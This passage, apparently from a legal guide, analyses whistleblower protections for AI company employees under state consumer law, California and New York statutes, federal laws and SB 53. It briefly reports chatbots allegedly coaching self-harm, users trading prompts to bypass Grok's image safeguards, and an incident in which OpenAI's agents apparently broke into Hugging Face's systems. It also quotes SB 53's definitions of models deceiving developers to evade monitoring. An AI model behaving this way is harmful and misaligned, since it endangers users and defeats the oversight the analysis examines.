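### What state attorneys general add

Every state has a consumer protection law, and many allow fines for a first violation. An employee can report to a state attorney general as well as the FTC, and one office may take up a case that another ignores. Attorneys general can usually demand documents before they sue, as the FTC can.

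The states became interested in chatbots well before the 2026 lawsuits. In August 2025, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton began investigating whether Meta and Character.AI had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools. The question, similar to the FTC's deception test, was whether the companies' descriptions led vulnerable users to expect something the products could not provide.

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June 2026, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate suits on 14 October. All but Arizona had Republican attorneys general, while the two attorneys general who sued over Grok in November were Democrats. An employee who doubts that one party's officials will listen can therefore report to the other party's.

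Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents, friends or the authorities. OpenAI says its version for teenagers has safeguards against content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders. It also wants policies that apply to the entire industry.

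OpenAI's internal tests could help Arizona by showing how often ChatGPT discouraged teenagers from seeking help. They might equally support the company's defence if they showed that such answers were rare or that its safeguards worked.

Some states want courts to change how companies build their products. Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The second request goes beyond false advertising, and a court may refuse to grant it under a consumer protection law. But an employee who can explain which guardrails work could help the state draft a more practical order.

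The lawsuits over Grok's sexualised images show how a state case can develop. xAI released image generation and editing to all Grok users in December 2025, according to Virginia's complaint, and users were soon making fake sexual images of real people. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in January and on the 16th sent xAI a cease and desist letter demanding that it immediately stop the creation and distribution of such images (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Such a letter is a warning and not a court order, but it makes it difficult for a company to claim later that it did not know of the problem.

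Virginia and Oregon sued in November. Announcing the case, Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, alleged that SpaceX had "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards" (Duncan, 2026, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*). SpaceX Super Intelligence, formerly xAI, says it promptly tightened protections and acts against users who try to break them.

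Part of Virginia's case concerns what the companies said after the scandal began. Rankin reports that X announced changes in January to stop users from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Virginia alleges that these statements were false or misleading, because users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. It also alleges that the companies were slow to respond when users openly traded prompts that got around the limits.

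An employee who tested the January changes would be an important witness. If she told her managers that the separate app still made these images, and X then announced that it had solved the problem, her message could help prove both deception and a willful violation. If her tests showed that the changes worked when X announced them, they would help the company. For the same reasons, test records from the days around any developer's announcement of a fix are especially worth keeping.

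The total under Virginia's proposed fine of $2,500 per willful violation depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 10,000 images, the fine would be $25 million. If it counted each misleading statement, the fine might be a few thousand dollars.

States can win much larger sums when they work together. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenage social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state. Levy reports that Meta also agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. Although the settlement concerned social media rather than chatbots, and the measures bind only Meta, it gives AI companies reason to take state lawsuits seriously. But the litigation took years, and such cases can outlast the product version an employee reported.

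### No award and no protection from the FTC

The FTC does not pay people who report unfair or deceptive practices, and the FTC Act does not forbid a company to retaliate against an employee for reporting them. In 2021, members of the House of Representatives introduced an FTC Whistleblower Act that would have provided awards and protection, but Congress did not pass it.

One part of the FTC Act shields certain businesses, such as consumer reporting agencies, from liability when they voluntarily tell the FTC about suspected fraud. It does not protect an engineer at an AI company. A separate federal law protects employees who report criminal antitrust violations, such as price-fixing, but a false safety claim is not one of these.

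The FTC can try to keep the engineer's name confidential, but it cannot get her job back if the company works out who she is and fires her. She would have to rely on another federal or state law for that, and should find out which one applies before she sends the letter. If the company also misled its investors about the image generator, she could report that to the SEC, which can pay awards and has its own rules against retaliation.

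## Protection from retaliation under general employment law

If a company fires an engineer for reporting its image generator, employment law can sometimes restore her job, but the FTC cannot. No single US statute protects everyone who reports a dangerous product. The engineer's rights depend partly on which state she works in and, under some federal laws, on whether her employer is publicly traded.

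### At-will employment and its exceptions

*At-will employment* is the default in almost every US state. Unless a contract provides otherwise, a company can dismiss an employee at any time, for a good reason, a bad reason or no reason. The main exception is Montana, which requires good cause after a probationary period.

Legislatures and courts have forbidden some reasons for dismissal, including race, sex and certain kinds of whistleblowing. They often acted after a scandal in one industry, so federal law has separate whistleblower provisions for airlines, nuclear plants, carmakers and others. Congress has not passed one for AI companies. Even if an employee at such a company proves that her dismissal was unfair, she can lose if her report doesn't fit a category that some law protects.

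### California: reports of suspected illegality

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, so the state's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, matters most to their staff. It protects employees who report to a government agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule.

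The homework chatbot tester could meet this standard. Consumer protection law forbids misleading promises, and her results contradicted what the company had told parents. Both her message to her manager and her letter to the attorney general would probably qualify. She would not have to cite a statute in either one, under a California appeals court's decision in *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019). Still, "our website is misleading parents" would give her a stronger case than "the chatbot isn't ready".

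Section 1102.5 applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it is for most testers. It also applies if the manager already knew about the problem, as the California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), a case about a bartender who had complained to a nightclub's owner about unpaid wages. According to the law firm guide *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, an employer also may not punish someone because it believes that the person may disclose such a problem.

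LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies two gaps in California Labor Code section 1102.5 that matter for AI. The section covers employees but not contractors, although AI companies often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. It also protects only reports of suspected legal violations, not warnings about dangers that break no law. SB 53 fills the second gap only for some safety staff and some catastrophic risks.

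LawAI also calls the civil penalty for retaliation, up to $10,000 per violation, "meagre" for a company with revenue above $500 million. An employee's lawsuit is a bigger threat. She can seek lost pay and other damages, and the court can order the company to pay her legal fees. If being fired cost her valuable equity, her claim could be worth millions of dollars.

### New York: dangers to public health or safety

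New York Labor Law section 740 also protects an employee who reasonably believes that her employer's conduct "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not the conduct is illegal. Since January 2022, the law has covered former employees and many independent contractors. A New York contractor who tested the homework chatbot could therefore have protection that a contractor in California lacks.

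The danger an employee reports has to be specific. A tester who has measured how often a chatbot gives self-harm instructions has a much better claim than a researcher who thinks AI development is going too fast. LawAI reads the New York law as covering a risk of significant harm to even one person, but some older New York decisions required a threat to the public at large.

Before going to a public body, an employee in New York must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer. Exceptions include cases where there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety, or where the employer's practice could reasonably be expected to endanger a child's welfare. The tester might rely on either exception, but she has already written to her manager and the safety team, which is safer if she can prove she did. Section 740 does not clearly protect a disclosure to a newspaper.

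### Dismissals that violate public policy

Courts in most states let employees sue over a dismissal that violates an important public policy. The California Supreme Court recognised this claim in *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), in which an employee said the oil company had fired him for refusing to help fix petrol prices. The policy must benefit the public and come from a constitution, statute or regulation, so a judge's general view that companies should build safe products is not enough.

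*Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998) is the closest precedent for a product tester. Green inspected aircraft parts and told his managers several times that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection. The company dismissed him, citing falling orders. The California Supreme Court let him sue because federal aviation regulations expressed a policy in favour of safe aircraft, even though he had complained only inside the company.

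An AI tester would have more trouble finding a regulation to support her claim, since the government has set detailed safety standards for aircraft parts but not for most chatbots. She could rely on consumer protection or child-safety laws. If she won, she might recover damages for emotional distress and, for especially bad conduct, punitive damages. But the claim generally requires a dismissal, so it would not help if the company only moved her to a worse team.

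New York's highest court refused to create such a claim in *Murphy v. American Home Products* (1983), so employees there depend mainly on statutes.

### Federal laws on fraud and securities

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars retaliation against employees of publicly traded companies, and of some of their contractors, who report suspected securities fraud, breaches of SEC rules, or mail, wire or bank fraud. They can report to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. Employees at Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta can use this law, but those at OpenAI and Anthropic generally can't until their companies go public.

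Sarbanes-Oxley does not mention product safety, but it protects employees who report suspected wire fraud, which may include some consumer cases. If a listed company knowingly lied on its website to sell subscriptions to parents, an employee could reasonably suspect wire fraud. Courts and the US Labor Department have not always agreed on whether the fraud must also affect shareholders. The employee has to complain to the department within 180 days of the retaliation, a deadline that is easy to miss while negotiating severance pay.

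The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies and can give an employee who wins her case double back pay. But the US Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the Act protects only people who have reported a possible securities violation to the SEC. Somers had told his managers but not the SEC, so it did not cover him. An employee who reports internally first at her company's request could be left without this protection if the company fires her before she writes to the SEC.

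The table shows how these laws might apply if the company fired the homework chatbot tester. The middle columns assume she reported to someone the law covers.

| Law | She reports the false promise to parents | She reports a danger that breaks no law | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | Probably protected | Not protected | 3 years to sue |
| New York section 740 | Probably protected | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | 2 years |
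| California public policy claim | Possibly protected | Probably not protected | 2 years |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Possibly, if the company is listed and she suspects fraud | Not protected | 180 days |
| Dodd-Frank | Only if investors were also misled and she told the SEC | Not protected | 6 years |

### Could the consumer product safety law cover a chatbot?

Another federal provision, 15 U.S.C. 2087, protects employees who report unsafe consumer products. Congress added it in 2008, after a series of recalls of toys containing lead paint. It applies to manufacturers, distributors and retailers, including private ones. An employee can report to the company, the federal government or a state attorney general, and needs only a reasonable belief that someone has violated a law enforced by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC).

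Section 2087 could protect many warnings about danger. A manufacturer must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately if it learns of a defect that could create a substantial product hazard, or of an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. An employee who knows that her company has hidden such a defect can therefore report a violation even if no safety standard covers the product. If section 2087 applied to chatbots, it would protect many of the reports that section 1102.5 does not.

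The difficulty is the definition of a consumer product, which is "any article, or component part thereof", made or distributed for consumers to use at home, at school, for recreation or elsewhere. An employee could argue that this is deliberately broad. Its listed exclusions include cars, drugs and aircraft, but not software. The CPSC already deals with software that makes a physical product dangerous. When it announced the recall of Onewheel electric skateboards in 2023, for example, the remedy for several models was a software update. A chatbot inside a talking teddy bear would be part of an article that a parent buys, so an employee who reported that the bear explained how to light matches would have a good argument that the definition covers it.

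A company that offers a chatbot only through a website would reply that an "article" is a physical thing. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the word had that meaning in a trade statute and did not cover digital files sent over the internet. The company could add that the CPSC has always dealt mainly with fires, falls, choking and poisoning, and that Congress would have mentioned software if it had wanted the agency to oversee everything a computer writes. Some judges have treated apps as products in injury lawsuits, but they were applying state law.

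The employee has the better argument that section 2087 covers her product if it is a toy, but the company has the better argument against coverage if it is a chatbot on a website. A phone app falls in between, probably closer to the website. No known decision applies section 2087 to a stand-alone generative product. An employee might still argue that she reasonably believed the law covered her chatbot, even if a court later decided it did not. She would have to file her complaint with the Labor Department within 180 days, so she should not wait for another case to settle the question.

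### How an employee proves retaliation

An employee generally has to prove four things:

- **A protected report.** She told someone the law covers about something the law covers.
- **Knowledge.** The people who decided to punish her knew about the report or suspected it.
- **Harm.** The company dismissed or demoted her, or did something else that seriously affected her job.
- **A causal link.** The report helped to cause the harm.

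Anonymous reporting can make it harder for an employee to prove that her employer knew she had made the report. If the tester used an anonymous hotline and the company fired her a month later, she would need evidence that a manager had guessed who she was. Emailing her manager would be less private but would give her much better proof that the company knew.

The causal link between the report and the firing is usually the hardest part of a retaliation claim to prove, because managers rarely write down that they fired someone for complaining. Employees instead rely on indirect evidence, such as the company acting within days of the report, changing its explanation later, or keeping a colleague who had broken the same rule. For many Labor Code claims, a 2023 California law presumes retaliation if the employer acts against the employee within 90 days of the protected conduct, although the employer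 can rebut this presumption.

California courts once used a three-step test for claims under section 1102.5. According to JD Supra, the employee first had to show a protected report, harm and a causal link. The employer then gave a legitimate reason for its action, and the employee had to prove that this reason was a pretext. The test works badly when a company had more than one motive, because the company's stated reason can be true but incomplete.

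Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG Architectural Finishes, lost under this test at first. He reported to the company's ethics hotline that his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a shop. PPG later fired him, citing poor performance, and a federal trial judge ruled that he had not shown this was a pretext. Lawson appealed, and the federal appeals court asked California's highest court which test applied, according to Proskauer's *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022).

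In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes*, the California Supreme Court applied the two-step test in Labor Code section 1102.6 to whistleblower retaliation claims. Justice Kruger explained that the employee must first show that retaliation was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the employer's action against her. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway "for legitimate, independent reasons." AALRR's *California Supreme Court Confirms Worker Friendly Evidentiary Standard for Whistleblower Retaliation Claims* describes this higher standard as a high probability that a fact is true.

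The company might be cutting five of its twenty testers for budget reasons when the homework chatbot tester writes to the attorney general, and an angry manager adds her name to the layoff list. Under the old test, the company could point to the budget cuts, which were real. Under section 1102.6, she would win the first step by showing that her letter was one reason she was put on the list. The company would then need strong evidence that she would have lost her job anyway, such as a ranking of testers made before she wrote the letter.

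The second step still gives employers a complete defence. In *Ververka v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2024), a California appeals court held that an employer is not liable under section 1102.5 if it proves that it would have taken the same action without the employee's report. This defence applies even if the employer resented the report and let it influence the decision.

Sarbanes-Oxley and section 2087 use similar burdens of proof. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court confirmed that an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. New York's section 740 has no comparable two-step rule, but it gives the employer a defence if the action was based on something other than the employee's protected conduct.

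### Devin Kim's suit against xAI and SpaceX

Devin Kim's lawsuit could show how a California court applies these rules to an engineer at an AI company. Kim was among the first people to join xAI in 2024 and soon became a leader there, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He led research tooling for Grok and is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI.

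On 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX planned to go public, Kim sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, in California state court. He alleges he repeatedly warned that xAI was neglecting safety, especially with Grok. According to the complaint, this neglect "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", ranging from encouraging discrimination to helping spread weapons of mass destruction.

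Kim blames his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rather than Musk. He alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Ba ignored this and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Ba of trying to avoid safety testing that the European Union required for the Grok Code 1 model. Ba allegedly preferred to release a riskier model rather than one that performed worse.

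Kim planned to present safety findings to xAI's leaders in the week of 15 September 2025. He says Ba met him before the presentation and fired him without a clear explanation. He accuses the companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law, and wants compensation, punitive damages and a declaration that they acted unlawfully.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment. As of December 2026, there is no publicly known answer to the complaint, motion to dismiss it or court ruling. Kim's account is therefore still a set of allegations, and the companies may dispute all of it.

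If Kim's account is accurate, knowledge and harm should be easy to prove, since Ba heard his complaints and then fired him. The cancelled presentation could also help prove causation. Even if xAI argued that Kim's earlier complaints were too vague, section 1102.5 forbids an employer to fire an employee because it believes the employee may disclose a violation to someone with authority over the employee.

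It is less certain whether he made a protected report. Kim apparently warned that xAI would break the law, whereas section 1102.5 refers to information that discloses a violation. His lawyers will probably need to show that he described something xAI was already doing, or that he refused to take part in an activity that would have been illegal. Section 1102.5 also covers state and federal statutes and local, state and federal rules, but does not mention foreign law. The claim about avoiding EU testing may be his most concrete example of a broken rule, but it might not count unless xAI's conduct also broke an American law. SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026, so its protection for warnings about catastrophic risk came too late for him.

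The companies could also defend themselves with records. They might meet the clear and convincing standard if emails from August 2025 show that Ba had already decided to replace Kim because of his work. That will be much harder if the first mention of Kim's dismissal comes a day after Ba saw the slides for the presentation. Any reason the companies give now may look like an afterthought because they gave no clear explanation at the meeting, although the lack of one does not prove retaliation, since an at-will employer need not give a reason.

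### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026. She had opposed "adult mode", a planned setting that would let ChatGPT have sexual and other mature conversations with adults. According to The Currency, which carried the Wall Street Journal's report, OpenAI dismissed her after a leave of absence and told her the reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". TechSpot reports that the dismissal followed an accusation by the colleague, and that OpenAI denied the dismissal was connected to any issue she had raised.

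The order of events looks suspicious, but it fits either account. A company could use a weak complaint as an excuse to remove a critic. It would also have to deal with a serious complaint against a critic, because ignoring discrimination can itself be illegal and raising a safety concern does not make an employee immune from discipline.

Both motives could also have been present. If Beiermeister sued under section 1102.5 and proved that her objections contributed to the decision, OpenAI would have to show that it would have fired her anyway. A court would consider when the colleague complained, who investigated, what the witnesses said and whether OpenAI had fired other executives over similar findings. She would also have to show that her objections were protected. Arguing that adult mode was a bad idea would probably not be enough, but warning that it would illegally expose children to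 sexual material might be.

Almost none of this evidence is public. OpenAI has good reason to protect the colleague's privacy, and publishing details of an accusation could lead to a defamation claim. Journalists can interview people on both sides, but they can't make a company hand over its investigation file. In a lawsuit, the employee's lawyers can demand the file and question the decision-makers under oath. But many cases settle before trial, and compulsory arbitration can keep the evidence private even if there is a hearing.

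The dispute over the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired that autumn is even more complicated, because the alleged misconduct concerns how they shared or obtained information. OpenAI says it acted after a thorough investigation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specifics, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

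One of the three, Tomek Korbak, says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Jasmine Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

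Wang's account would be fairly easy to check against access logs and the IT request. Korbak's is harder to check because there may be no written record of what OpenAI allowed him to tell METR. Even if his account is accurate, section 1102.5 would not generally protect what he told METR, because it is a private organisation. He would have a stronger claim if he could show that OpenAI fired him for raising a suspected violation with his managers.

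### How an engineer in Washington State would stand

Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, wrote to Washington's senators and attorney general about the company, which is based in the state. An engineer who works in Washington could not usually rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, even if the report concerned an OpenAI model built in California. Washington has no general whistleblower statute for private employees, so if Microsoft fired Jones, he would depend mainly on a state-law claim for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy.

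Washington's Supreme Court recognised this claim in *Thompson v. St. Regis Paper* (1984), after a financial controller said his employer had fired him for introducing accounting controls that federal law required. The court has since applied it to whistleblowers, and in *Dicomes v. State* (1989) it considered how serious the employer's wrongdoing was and whether the employee had reported it reasonably. The employee must also show that the report was a substantial factor in the dismissal, which is harder to prove than under California's contributing-factor standard.

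Jones could point to Washington's Consumer Protection Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices. His complaint that Microsoft rated an app "E for Everyone" while knowing it made violent and sexual images fits that law well, though his complaint about the quality of OpenAI's training data fits less well. He could also argue that he reported reasonably, since he went to his managers first and left the details of the bypass out of his public letters. Microsoft might reply that posting on LinkedIn was unreasonable while its internal review was still open.

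Sarbanes-Oxley might also protect Jones, because Microsoft is publicly traded. But he would have to show that he reasonably suspected fraud or a breach of SEC rules, and he wrote mostly about harm to the public. He would have a stronger claim if he had told the board that Microsoft was misleading its investors about the safety of its AI products.

Jones kept his job, and Washington's public policy claim does little for an employee whose company punishes her without firing her. In *White v. State* (1997), the state's Supreme Court refused to extend the claim to a nurse whose employer had transferred her after she reported suspected patient abuse. If Microsoft had moved Jones to a worse post, he would probably have needed a federal law to challenge the transfer.

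## Laws and bills written for AI employees in the United States

In most states, an engineer who warns about a dangerous but lawful AI model has little protection if her employer fires her. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53, passed in 2025, has protected some employees of the largest AI developers when they report a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. Congress has been considering a broader bill since May 2025 but has not passed it.

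### Which companies and employees SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to *frontier developers*, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. If a frontier developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a *large frontier developer* and has extra duties, including providing an anonymous reporting channel.

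To be a frontier developer, a company must have used that much computing power itself. The homework chatbot company licenses its model from a larger firm, so it does not qualify, and SB 53's new protections do not cover its tester.

In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers under SB 53, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list is probably longer now, because companies have trained several newer models since then. The revenue of xAI's much richer parent, SpaceX, also counts towards the $500 million threshold for large developers. SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders often have to estimate it.

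A *covered employee* is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death, injury or property loss.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
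- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

It is unclear how many people this definition includes. LawAI points out that anyone who works on information security helps prevent the theft of model weights, so a broad reading could cover a large share of a company's staff. A narrow reading might include only the few people on a safety team who study catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, and until then an engineer outside the safety team can't be sure she is covered.

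### What they may report, and to whom

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency duties. In either case, she needs reasonable cause to believe that her information shows the danger or breach.

The danger must be a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage from one incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

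SB 53 excludes dangers from information a model provides if people could find substantially the same information outside an AI model. It also excludes dangers from lawful federal government activity, so a researcher who objects to a lawful military use of her company's model could not rely on this part of the law.

The Hugging Face breach shows how demanding the test is. Suppose a covered employee at OpenAI had predicted that the company's agents would break into another company's systems. An autonomous cyberattack is one of the listed kinds of incident, but she would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that the attack could reach the threshold for a catastrophic risk, which most break-ins do not.

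A covered employee is protected when she reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. She can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

SB 53's protection for warnings of danger does not cover warnings sent to California's Office of Emergency Services, even though developers report their own incidents to that office and any member of the public can report a critical safety incident there. An employee who wants that protection can write to the attorney general instead.

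Breaches of SB 53 are much easier to report than dangers. Any employee of a frontier developer, including one who is not a covered employee, can report a breach under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, and the report does not have to involve 50 casualties.

SB 53 gives some safety promises legal force. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risks, when it uses outside evaluators and how it protects its model weights. If a developer promises in its framework to get an outside evaluation before each major release and then skips one, an employee who reports this is reporting a violation of law and does not have to show that the model was dangerous.

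SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. For large frontier developers, the ban covers statements about whether they follow their framework.

Under SB 53, the attorney general may share a covered employee's report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after strongly considering risks such as the exposure of trade secrets. The report is exempt from public records requests, which helps protect the employee, but LawAI notes that the law does not guarantee anonymity or confidentiality to employees who report to the state.

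### The internal channel and the "good faith" gap

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a reasonable way to report dangers and breaches anonymously inside the company. It must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and any action it has taken, so it needs a way to message someone it may not be able to identify.

At least once a quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses one of them of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. Sharing the reports this way makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning. Under OpenAI's policy, by contrast, Compliance can close a safety concern without telling the board.

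All frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights. They can either post permanent notices in the workplace and give new and remote staff the same information, or give every covered employee a written notice each year and have them acknowledge it. The statute mentions only covered employees, although Greenberg Traurig says the duty extends to all employees. If a company informs only covered employees, many other staff may not know that they can report breaches too.

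A covered employee can be entitled to use the internal channel and still lose a retaliation claim under SB 53. She may use the channel if she believes *in good faith*, meaning sincerely, that there is a danger or a breach. To win the claim, she needs *reasonable cause to believe* it, so her belief must also make sense given what she knew.

Suppose a biologist at a large frontier developer reads two conversations in which a new model discusses a dangerous virus. She sincerely believes the model could help someone make a weapon, and she reports this through the anonymous channel without first comparing the answers with published research. Only four people could have seen the conversations, so her manager guesses who wrote the report and fires her. If a court finds that any competent biologist would have recognised the answers as textbook material, she has no claim under SB 53, even though she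 used the channel properly.

The lower standard is sensible because companies should want to hear half-formed concerns. Checking one internally takes little effort and can catch a serious problem early. But the law leaves people with such concerns unprotected. California could fix this by protecting any good-faith report made through the internal channel, while keeping the higher standard for reports to the government. Until it does, the biologist would be safer if she did the comparison first and kept a record of it.

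LawAI adds that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the person behind an anonymous report. The law also does not define "reasonable", so a company could apparently assign the reporting channel to its own lawyers or to an executive whose decisions employees may criticise.

### What a covered employee can win

A covered employee can sue under SB 53, and the court can make the developer pay her legal fees if she wins. The burden of proof is the same as under section 1102.5.

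She can also ask a court for a temporary order while her case continues, for example to stop the company from dismissing her. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider whether its conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. The order could matter more to her than damages several years later, particularly if she has shares about to vest. The company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

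SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make or enforce contracts that stop covered employees from making these reports. A confidentiality agreement therefore can't prevent the biologist from sending her results to the attorney general, but it may still prevent her from giving them to a newspaper.

### Who shaped the bill

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate the most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his first, SB 1047, in September 2024. That bill would have imposed much heavier safety duties on developers, and its whistleblower section would have covered contractors as well as employees. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report (Bommasani et al.) supported transparency and whistleblower protection, and Wiener built SB 53 around both.

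Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. Its sponsors included the advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed it, arguing that separate state rules would burden companies. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had joined comparable federal or European arrangements. The final law includes a limited version of this idea, under which the state can let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents.

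The bill became narrower as it moved through the legislature. According to an analysis written for the California Legislature, an earlier version would have protected any employee who reported a "critical risk". Amendments also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers. Legislators wrote in their findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

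That explains the revenue threshold but not why an employee's job should determine whether she may warn of a disaster. Legislators may have wanted reports from people able to judge the risk, and LawAI accepts this as an advantage of the final version. But an engineer who comes across a danger outside her own job may have to persuade a covered colleague to report it.

### Are the limits too tight?

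Critics mostly object to the threshold of more than 50 casualties. Taken literally, it means the law does not protect an employee who foresees 40 deaths. LawAI calls the threshold unprecedented and says it could discourage reports, because nobody can calculate exactly how many people a new kind of model might harm.

Supporters of a high threshold can argue that SB 53 is about disasters and that other laws already deal with smaller harms. This argument fails when a smaller danger breaks no other law. They can also argue that the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe in the risk and does not have to prove a number. That is fairly convincing for biological weapons, since anyone who thinks a model could help spread a disease can reasonably expect many casualties. It is weaker for an AI agent that interferes with one hospital's equipment, for example.

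The harm must also come from a single incident. LawAI gives an example that would not qualify, a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times. A chatbot that encouraged self-harm in hundreds of private conversations would fit that description. The single-incident rule keeps SB 53 from becoming a general product safety law, but an employee might have better evidence of such gradual harm than of any future catastrophe.

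SB 53 leaves out contractors, as section 1102.5 does, but some contractors may legally count as employees. California generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show, among other things, that the work is outside its usual business. A full-time tester would have a good argument that testing models is part of an AI developer's usual business. That argument would not help the staff of an independent evaluation company, because they work for that company and not for the developer.

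SB 53 doesn't protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. A warning about a biological weapon could itself contain dangerous details, so there is a strong case for sending it to the government first. But that case depends on the government being able to act. LawAI points out that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law.

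The penalties are also lopsided. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a large frontier developer lies about its framework, fails to follow it or hides an incident, but the maximum fine for retaliation is still $10,000. As under section 1102.5, a company that fired a researcher for reporting such a lie would face a bigger threat from her lawsuit than from the retaliation fine.

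Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less are also forbidden to make false statements about catastrophic risk, and their employees can report such statements. But the $1 million penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a protected report about a smaller one may lead to no fine.

### The first year

It is too early to say whether employees are using SB 53. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. No official figures are available before then, and the employees' reports are exempt from public records requests. As of December 2026, no court decision on a retaliation claim under SB 53 is publicly known.

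The best-known complaint of the first year came from an outside watchdog group, the Midas Project, which alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's published framework required. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied and that the group had misread the framework. An employee who had worked on the release could have told the attorney general which safeguards were in place and how OpenAI's staff had understood the requirement.

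The dispute over OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers that autumn exposed another limit of SB 53. Even if all three were covered employees, the law would not protect them for giving an outside evaluator such as METR more information than the company allowed, because it does not list outside evaluators among its protected recipients. It does require developers to describe in their frameworks how they use such evaluators.

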